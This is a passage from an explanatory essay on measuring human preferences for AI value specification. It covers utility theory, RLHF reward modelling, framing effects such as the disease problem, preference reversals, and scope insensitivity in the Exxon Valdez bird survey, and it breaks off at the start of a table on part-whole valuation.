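# Measuring Human Preferences for Value Specification: Framing, Magnitude and Comparison Between People

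## What measuring a preference involves

Preference measurement turns what people say or do into a record of what they want. Economists use such records to put a value on clean air or a new road, and AI developers use them to decide how a language model should answer. For developers, the record serves value specification, which means stating what an AI system should pursue in a form that they can train it on or that it can optimise. They measure preferences because nobody knows how to write down the whole objective. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it. So a developer shows people examples, collects their reactions, and computes an objective from the reactions.

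Turning people's reactions into an objective takes several steps. A person answers a question, a researcher turns the answer into a number, and an algorithm combines the numbers from many people. Most of the vocabulary for these steps comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a preference as a comparison, in which preferring A over B means considering A more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. A person's preferences form an ordering when they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the person ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C.

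Both conditions have critics. Completeness seems plausible when the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when a person must compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence, which philosophers call the money pump. Suppose someone is willing to trade A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. If they start with A, they trade it for B, then trade B for C, then pay a dollar to get A back. They end up with A and one dollar less, and the cycle can repeat.

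Utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Many different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. If a person likes outcome A best, then B, then C, the scores 3, 2, 1 represent this ordering, and so do 100, 2, 1. A utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

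Ordinal utility is enough for picking a favourite, but not for making trade-offs. Suppose an AI system that maximises the average score can either deliver B for certain or take an action with a one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of C. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1, the risky action averages about 1.67, so the system chooses B. If they score 100, 2 and 1, the risky action averages 34, so the system chooses that instead. Both sets of scores give the same ranking, so the ranking can't determine which choice is right. The same arithmetic would decide whether to give the person A on one day and C on two others, or B on all three.

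A utility is cardinal when the relative sizes of the differences between its values are meaningful, as well as their order. If A, B and C have cardinal utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the step from B to A is worth as much as the step from C to B. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the step from B to A is worth 98 times as much as the step from C to B. Anyone who adds or averages scores treats them as cardinal, whether or not the evidence supports doing so.

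### Utility from choices between lotteries

Researchers usually get from an order of preferences to a cardinal utility by asking people about gambles. Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944.

In the encyclopedia's example, a person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. A researcher offers a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, then varies the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the person's preference scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, which equals the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). A person who was indifferent at a chance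 of 1/20 would see Bangkok as barely better than Amsterdam, relative to Cardiff.

The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary. A researcher could instead put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, but would then have to put Bangkok at 4, three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new utility is four times the old one, plus one. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and units, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both. Likewise, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on either utility scale.

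Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists if and only if the person's preferences among lotteries satisfy continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize, at the same probability, into two lotteries leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, on a scale that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

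Many people do not satisfy these axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the second option. Because both options changed in the same way, the switch violates the independence axiom, and no utility function can represent both choices as maximising expected utility. Many people who choose this way see nothing irrational in it. Lottery-based utility is therefore well defined for people who satisfy the axioms and at best an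 approximation for everyone else.

### Stated and revealed preferences, and how researchers collect them

A researcher takes a stated preference from what a person says in a survey, a rating or a written instruction, and infers a revealed preference from what a person chooses. The second term reflects a theory, popular among economists, that preferences simply represent choice behaviour. On this theory, a person's preferences are automatically complete, meaning that they rank every pair of options, because a person who faces two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, so a person can choose between two options without having a preference that ranks them.

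Most preference measurements use pairwise choices, rating scales or willingness to pay. In a pairwise choice, a person picks the better of two options. The task is easy, but a single answer gives only the order of the options, not how strongly the person prefers one to the other. On a rating scale, a person gives a number, say from 1 to 7, so the answers appear to show the strength of a preference. Whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7 depends on the person's reporting function, the rule by which they turn an inner degree of liking into a number. Willingness to pay is the most money a person says or shows they would give up for something. It puts very different goods on one scale, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one for the same benefit.

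AI developers could use many other formats. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) list approval votes, full and partial rankings, and imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9". They want a format to be natural for people to give, informative about their values, and usable in training. An open comment box meets the first two requirements, but in their view the methods of 2024 could not use the comments directly. The format also matters because wording and layout can change people's answers even when the outcomes stay the same.

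### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In AI, these instruments are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to produce outputs that a model of human judgments scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three stages and named the result InstructGPT.

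The researchers first used a screening test to help choose 40 contractors to hire as annotators, the people who rate or compare AI outputs to produce training data. The annotators wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The annotators then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons from these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score meant to predict the annotators' preference. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

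The procedure worked as intended. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the method aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers. "Stated" is accurate because annotators, although they do make a choice, are usually not affected by which answer wins.

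RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this process as a combination of imitation training, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. RLHF dominates preference training, which largely shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Human comparisons therefore matter most where no automatic check could replace them.

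The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one option over the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a chance of about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Training uses the same formula to infer scores from observed choices. The reward model's scores are poor at first, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen output scores 1 higher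 than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Lottery-based utility can use any unit, but these scores cannot, because doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%. The unit is set by how consistently people choose. A large gap between two scores means that annotators nearly always pick the same output. It measures how much better that output is only if people disagree or make mistakes less often as the stakes grow. That assumption is reasonable for many pairs of answers, but it can be badly wrong. Nearly every annotator will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the gap will be wide. If half of them overlook a dangerous error in a drug dose, the gap between the safe answer and the dangerous one may be close to zero.

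This matters because the last stage of RLHF depends on how far apart the scores are, which a ranking alone doesn't show. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues review, training maximises the language model's average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. In the idealised solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores are one unit apart, the higher-scoring one ends up with 73% of their combined probability at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

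### Four assumptions behind a measured objective

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is about whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, and it describes the measurement model on which RLHF relies. In this model, people have preferences about the responses they see, the annotation task captures these preferences, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. An objective that must also handle magnitudes and trade one person's interests against another's depends on four assumptions.

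The most basic assumption is that the answer reflects a preference. An annotator who has no preference between two responses must still choose one, and the dataset records that choice like any other.

For an objective to weigh large outcomes against small ones, the values people state must also increase appropriately with the size of the outcome. The increase need not be proportional, since a tenth holiday may well be worth less to a person than the first. But if people put the same value on preventing 200 deaths as on preventing 2,000, a system that took their figures literally would have no reason to prevent the other 1,800.

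When several people answer, the scale has to mean the same thing to all of them. One person's 6 out of 7 may express the same degree of liking as another's 4. Pairwise choices avoid numbers but still depend on a shared criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

Finally, an objective that sums over a population makes a separate assumption, that gains can be added across people. In the holiday example, two people may rank the three cities alike and both be indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery when it gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 for both. Yet a trip to Cardiff could fulfil a lifelong wish for one person and be only the least unpleasant of three unpleasant trips for the other. Adding their utilities requires a common unit, which choices between lotteries do not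 supply.

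## How wording and question format change the answer

An answer that reflects a preference should not depend on how the question is asked. Decision theorists divide this idea into two requirements. Description invariance requires that different descriptions of the same outcomes lead to the same preference. For example, a researcher who offers someone a guaranteed trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam assumes that the person would answer the same way whether the lottery is described as "a 3/4 chance of Cardiff" or "a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam". Procedure invariance requires that different methods of asking, such as offering a choice and requesting a price, lead to the same ranking. Preference measurement relies on both requirements, but people often violate them in predictable directions.

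### The disease problem

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes what people prefer. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the students chose Program A.

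Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. Only 22% chose Program C.

Programs A and C are the same, because saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die. Programs B and D are also the same. A student can reasonably prefer the certain option in both versions or the gamble in both, but no utility function over the number of survivors can rank A above B and also D above C. Each student saw only one version, so we can't tell which students would have switched. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently with the other wording, because the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points.

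Later studies mostly found the same pattern, but with a smaller effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples, replacing the United States with each sample's own country. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reports their effect as d = 0.60, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between the two groups, and translates this into a change from 36% to 64%, compared with 22% to 72% among the original students. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect of almost the same size.

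The result also appears with numbers other than 600 and subjects other than disease. Kühberger describes a 2022 study by DeKay and colleagues that varied the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the probabilities and the layout of the question. The gap between the two wordings averaged about 26 percentage points and persisted across almost all of these variations. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 studies close to the original found that 63% of people chose the certain option when the outcomes were worded as gains and 41% when they were worded as losses.

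One attempt to reproduce the framing effect during the pandemic failed. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 to choose between two ways of loosening COVID restrictions, with 600 deaths a week at stake in their state. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 points and could easily have arisen by chance. The evidence does not fit well with the obvious explanation that people think harder about a real threat. The gap was larger, about 20 points, among people who knew someone who had died of COVID, although this group was too small for a firm conclusion. Gaines also compared the result with 11 other estimates from 2020. Most were at least as large as the estimate from the 36 samples, and it made little difference whether the question mentioned COVID or an unnamed disease.

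The effects of other wording changes vary widely. In 1941, 62% of American respondents said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found an even larger difference between the two wordings. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.50 when different people saw different wordings. There were signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

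Describing food by its good side (80% lean) instead of its bad side (20% fat) also improves people's attitudes to it. Kühberger reviews a meta-analysis of 25 food studies in which this wording had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on what people intended to do (d = 0.05). Health messages that stress the benefits of acting work about as well as messages that stress the drawbacks of not acting. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction for wording to every question.

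### How prospect theory explains the switch

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording of a question can move that point. "200 people will be saved" encourages people to use 600 deaths as the reference point, so the program looks like a gain of 200 lives. "400 people will die" encourages them to use no deaths, so the same program looks like a loss of 400 lives.

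A value function then turns each gain or loss into a subjective value. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of a gain of x as x^0.88 and the value of a loss of x as −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent is below 1, so each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. A loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, which economists call loss aversion.

If people take the probabilities at face value, the two programs have these values when the question counts lives saved:

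Certain option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

Gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

The gamble is worth about 0.88 of the certain option, so people should choose certainty. When the question counts deaths, the values are:

Certain option: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439

Gamble: 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418

The gamble is now about 0.95 times as bad as the certain loss, so people should choose the gamble. This switch comes entirely from the exponent. Tripling the number of lives saved less than triples the value, and raising the number of deaths by half raises the disvalue by less than half. Loss aversion has no influence, because the factor 2.25 multiplies both losses and any other positive factor would leave their order the same.

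Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people underweight moderate and high probabilities. This makes a chance of a gain less attractive and a chance of a loss less frightening, which strengthens both the preference for a sure gain and the preference for gambling to avoid a sure loss.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but leaves several findings unexplained. About a quarter of the original students chose against its prediction in each version of the question, and the theory doesn't predict how much people should vary. The 1992 version of the theory also implies that the pattern should reverse at low probabilities, with people seeking risk for gains and avoiding it for losses. Kühberger and colleagues looked for this reversal in their 1999 meta-analysis and did not find it.

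Deleting part of the question produces a result that is harder for prospect theory to explain. The description of Program B includes a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved. In prospect theory, saving nobody has a value of zero, so removing those words should change nothing. Yet Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears without them. A rival account, fuzzy-trace theory, can explain this. It holds that people reduce the numbers to a simple gist, so they compare "some people will be saved" with "some people will be saved or no one will be saved", and the first sounds better. Without the final clause, both options have the same gist, that some people will be saved, so the gist gives no reason to prefer either.

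### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

Describing the certain option in full also removes the effect. The description of Program A leaves out the other 400 people, while that of Program B covers all 600 in either outcome. In several experiments, people chose in much the same way whether they read that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, or that 400 would die and 200 would not.

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, takes this as evidence that people do not read the numbers as researchers intend. In everyday speech, a number often sets a lower limit. Someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may have $25. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, Program A is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, Program C is worse than the gamble. A person who wanted to save as many lives as possible would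 then choose A in one version and D in the other.

Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone. After participants had chosen, he asked how they had understood the number in the certain option, and 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as "at least". When the question specified what would happen to all 600 people, only 24% read it that way, and the wording no longer affected the choice.

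These results are suggestive, but people reported how they had interpreted the wording after choosing, so some may have picked the interpretation that justified their choice. Adding the word "exactly" to the question gives a cleaner test. When Mandel did this, the gap between the two versions fell from 32 percentage points (58% against 26%) to 16 (59% against 43%). But he had only about 38 people per version, and a fall of this size could easily have been due to chance.

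In their blog post *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used the word when running the test in class. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting exactly 400 die.

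The effect can therefore occur without people misreading the number, although misreading may add to it for some people. Misreading also can't fully explain why a complete description removes the effect, because "exactly 200 people will be saved" already implies that the other 400 will die. A complete description more likely removes the effect because it shows people the deaths and the survivors together, so neither wording makes the certain option look purely good or purely bad.

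### Information in the choice of words

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offer a different defence of people who respond to wording, arguing that a speaker's choice of description is itself evidence. People tend to call a glass half full when it was previously empty and half empty when it was previously full, so a listener can infer which it probably was. Similarly, someone who reports that a program will save 200 people may be implying that 200 is more than expected. A listener who infers that the program is good, and chooses it, has used the evidence sensibly.

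*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the difference between logical equivalence and information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each can be true only when the other is, as with "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die". They are information equivalent only if a listener would learn the same relevant facts from both. A doctor who mentions survival may favour the treatment, while one who mentions death may be warning against it, so it would be strange to call a patient irrational for noticing the difference.

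Answer options can carry information too. In a 1985 German experiment, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours when they saw the lower scale. Klein and colleagues later replicated this result. Respondents apparently took the middle of the scale to be normal and placed themselves near it.

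In an experiment, a researcher usually assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about any program or treatment. But participants do not know this, and they interpret the wording as they would in ordinary conversation. This explanation works best for simple evaluations, such as the survival rate of a treatment, and less well for some other evidence. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Their preferences shifted with their expectations in much the same way as people's preferences shift with wording. No speaker's opinion could have influenced the birds, so a change of reference point can alter attitudes to risk without any language. This does not show that the disease problem works the same way.

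### When a frame-dependent answer is an error

McKenzie and colleagues give a second reason why an answer that changes with the wording need not be irrational. The person's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose someone thinks a hat is worth between $10 and $20. They would buy it for $8 and refuse to pay $25, but at $15 their values do not determine whether to buy it. If they buy the hat at that price under one description and refuse it under another, neither choice goes against anything they want.

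The same can happen when someone must trade one good against another. In the paper's example, a person gives one attribute between two and three times the weight of a second. An option that scores 5 on both attributes is better for them than one that scores 4 and 6, because a point on the first attribute is worth at least two on the second. But they cannot rank 5 and 5 against 4 and 7.5, because the trade is then 1 point for 2.5, which falls within their range of weights. Having no ranking is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would choose either option as soon as it became slightly better, whereas a person with no ranking could still be undecided after a small improvement.

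The disease problem is a special case because both programs save 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors is indifferent between them, and loses nothing by their own standard if the wording decides their choice. McKenzie and colleagues add that people often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently under different wordings, and that hearing arguments on both sides does little to change their minds. But Gaines recounts Kahneman's memory that a group of public-health officials responded with "embarrassed silence" when Tversky showed them that their answers conflicted.

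Some framing effects are much harder to justify. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions and let them look at both before answering either. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent of people chose the certain gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the certain loss.

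The popular combination adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When another group of 86 people saw the combined bets, all of them chose the better one. A similar pattern appeared in a version with real payments. Incomplete preferences cannot justify giving up $10 in every case, and it is hard to see what information the presentation could have conveyed to justify it.

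Another of their experiments presented one gamble in two forms. In the two-stage form, people had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they would get either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. In the one-stage form, people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which is the same choice with the probabilities multiplied out. Only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money. People seem to have treated the $30 in the two-stage form as certain, although they had only a 25% chance of getting it. An "at least" reading of the numbers would not explain this difference.

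Whether a respondent made an error is a separate question from whether a researcher can use the answer. A respondent might sensibly take a survey's wording as a hint that experts support one of the policies, but the survey then records some of the question writer's opinion as the respondent's own. If the respondent has no ranking of the options, the survey records an arbitrary choice that a different wording might have reversed. And if prospect theory is right, the answer partly reflects the respondent's attitude to gains and losses from a reference point that the researcher supplied. In each case the dataset contains a plain statement that one outcome is better than another, a claim the respondent has not committed to. Researchers who judge people's welfare from choices that depend on framing must therefore decide which frames to trust.

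### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

In all of these experiments the researcher changed the description and kept the type of question the same. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic kept the descriptions the same and changed the type of question. They presented people with pairs of bets. Each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of winning a modest amount, and a long shot, with a low chance of winning a large amount. For example, a pair could be a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, both worth $9 on average. People chose between the bets in each pair and, on a separate occasion, put a price on each bet by itself.

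Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, an inconsistency that economists and psychologists call a preference reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was much rarer. Random carelessness would have produced both kinds more evenly, so the way the question was asked was shifting answers in a particular direction.

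A reversal can cost money. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but values the safe bet at $5 and the long shot at $7. They would pay $7 for the long shot, exchange it for the safe bet, and sell that for $5. They would end up with no bet and $2 less than they started with. This is the money pump from the argument for transitivity, except that two of the three steps use prices.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the finding mattered to economics. In 1979 they published experiments designed to rule out many possible explanations, including careless answers from people with nothing at stake. Some participants received a flat fee, and others played for real money. To discourage bluffing over prices, they asked for the lowest price at which a participant would sell a bet and then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as the price,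 the participant sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the participant played the bet. A participant who maximises expected utility does best by naming their true value, because the stated price determines whether they sell but not how much they receive. Reversals remained common, and real money did not make them rarer.

The selling rule works only for people who satisfy the independence axiom, and the Allais choices show that many people don't. Reversals might therefore have come from people's attitudes to complicated lotteries. They might also have come from intransitive preferences, with no conflict between choosing and pricing. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested these possibilities by adding a guaranteed sum of money that lay between the two prices.

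In the example above, the sum could be $6. If the person prefers $6 to the long shot, which they priced at $7, they must have priced the long shot too high. If they prefer the safe bet to $6, they must have priced the safe bet too low. If they prefer the long shot to $6 and $6 to the safe bet, their prices are consistent with these choices, but their choices are intransitive because they also chose the safe bet over the long shot. Most reversals came from pricing the long shot too high, and intransitive choices accounted for only a small share.

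The usual explanation is that people pay most attention to whatever resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust for the chance of losing, but not by enough. The long shot has the larger prize, so this raises its price the most. People who choose between the bets do not have to name an amount, so the probability of winning has more influence.

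Neither method is obviously right. A researcher who relied on prices would conclude that many people prefer the long shot, while one who relied on choices would conclude the opposite. Collecting more answers would make each result more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together.

### Judging options together or separately

Christopher Hsee (1996) showed that preferences can reverse even when every answer is a price. He asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary looked like new, and the other had twice as many entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more, on average, for the one in good condition, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

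Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people don't know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number means little to them when they see only one dictionary. They can tell that a torn cover is bad without comparing it to anything. When they see the two dictionaries side by side, the difference in entries becomes clear, and having twice the content seems more important than having an intact cover.

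Comparing options gives people more information, which probably leads to a better choice in the case of the dictionary, since someone who buys it will use the entries for years. But a comparison can also make people care about a difference they would never notice afterwards. Two television screens may look very different side by side in a shop, although the buyer will take only one home and would have been equally happy with either.

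The choice between the two formats therefore depends on how people will encounter the outcome. People give more weight to features that are hard to evaluate alone when they compare two options, and more weight to features that are easy to judge alone when they rate a single option. AI developers face the same choice when they ask annotators to compare or rate answers, but a chatbot's users usually see one answer at a time.

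### Whether a preference exists before the question

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic drew a broader conclusion from framing effects and preference reversals, arguing that people often construct a preference while they are answering. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the view, people have no complete ordering to reveal, and they build one from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The wording and format of a question influence which considerations come to mind, so they help create the preference.

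Slovic's claim that people construct preferences when asked for them applies most strongly to unfamiliar or complicated choices and to choices between values that a person has never had to compare. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years already knows whether they like it. A constructed preference can still be informative. If a person chooses A over B in three quarters of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to record a weak preference for A. This works if the contexts bring out different considerations that matter to the person, but not if the answers depend on the order of the options or incidental wording.

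Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals, gave the main reply in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable underlying preferences but need practice to find out which choices satisfy them in a new situation. Their first answers are impulsive and easy to influence. With repeated decisions, real consequences and feedback, their choices become more consistent. On this view, a typical preference experiment measures people's choices at the very beginning of this process.

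John List (2003) found support for the reply among people who trade sports memorabilia. He randomly gave each participant one of two items of similar value, then offered to swap it for the other. About half should have accepted, because about half would have received the item they liked less. Inexperienced participants usually kept what they had been given, as if owning an item had made it more valuable. Professional dealers and other frequent traders swapped at close to the expected rate. List concluded that market experience itself reduced the effect, after testing whether people without this attachment were simply more likely to become traders.

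Consistency after practice does not prove that people have discovered a preference they already had. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) ran repeated experimental markets and found that people's bids tended to move towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. People in such markets become more consistent partly because they learn what to bid from earlier prices. A different starting price could lead them to settle on a different value.

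The evidence from markets also covers a narrow range of decisions. A card trader makes many similar trades, soon sees how each one turned out and can correct a bad habit. Nobody gets this kind of practice at choosing between a program that would save 200 lives for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving 600. Most moral and political questions are more like the disease problem than like card trading, so Plott's reply is weakest for the questions on which people's values differ the most.

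The disagreement affects what a researcher should do with inconsistent answers. If people have stable preferences that wording hides, the researcher can try to estimate and remove the distortion. Horter and colleagues (2026) explicitly make this assumption in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, where they give less weight to human feedback that appears biased. If people construct their preferences while answering, there may be no undistorted answer to recover. The researcher then has to decide which conditions make a constructed answer worth following, such as complete descriptions, time to think and a chance to see the same choice in more than one form, and that decision is partly a value judgment that the respondents have not made.

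## Why answers barely respond to the size of an outcome

A well-worded question in a sensible format can still fail to measure how much more a large outcome is worth than a small one. Economists call this failure scope insensitivity, which occurs when the value people state changes little or not at all even though the amount of the good changes a lot. Most of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a type of survey in which people say what they would pay for something that isn't sold in a market, such as a cleaner lake or the survival of a species.

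### The bird survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for the loss to people who would never visit the coast but still cared about it. Contingent valuation was the obvious way to estimate this loss, so Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method.

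Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay for nets to cover ponds of waste oil. Migrating birds die because they mistake these ponds for water. Each shopper filled in one version of the questionnaire, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges recalled in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Exxon stood to gain from the failure, but Kevin Boyle, another member of the team, wrote that the company had no influence on which studies the team chose or how it carried them out.

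The result affected American policy. After the spill, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration appointed an expert panel, which in 1993 accepted contingent valuation as evidence in damage claims if the surveys followed strict rules. One rule was that researchers should test whether answers respond to the size of the damage.

### Scope elasticity

Scope elasticity measures how strongly stated values respond to quantity. If people would pay WTP₁ for an amount Q₁ and WTP₂ for an amount Q₂, then

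scope elasticity = ln(WTP₂ / WTP₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that the stated value grows in proportion to the amount, and an elasticity of 0 means that it doesn't change. At 0.5, people would pay 10 times as much for 100 times as many birds. For the smallest and largest versions of the bird survey,

ln(88 / 80) / ln(200,000 / 2,000) ≈ 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

At this elasticity, doubling the number of birds raises the stated value by about 1.4%.

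The problem becomes serious when someone converts the answers into a price per bird. The average offer works out to 4 cents per bird among people who read about 2,000 birds, 0.39 cents among those who read about 20,000, and 0.044 cents among those who read about 200,000.

A developer might give one of these prices to an AI system that plans conservation work, and the system would multiply the price by the number of birds each plan would save. At 4 cents per bird, it would value saving 200,000 birds at $8,000 per person, although people asked about that outcome offered $88. At 0.044 cents per bird, it would value saving 2,000 birds at 88 cents per person, although people offered $80 for that outcome. The two prices differ by a factor of about 90 only because the questions gave different numbers of birds.

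### Valuing a part and the whole

A similar problem arises when one good contains another. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, telephoned three groups of between 66 and 78 people. One group said what they would pay for better environmental services, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much should go to rescue equipment and staff. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and the last group valued only rescue equipment and staff. The average answers were:

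| Service | Started with environmental services | Started with disaster preparedness | Rescue equipment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
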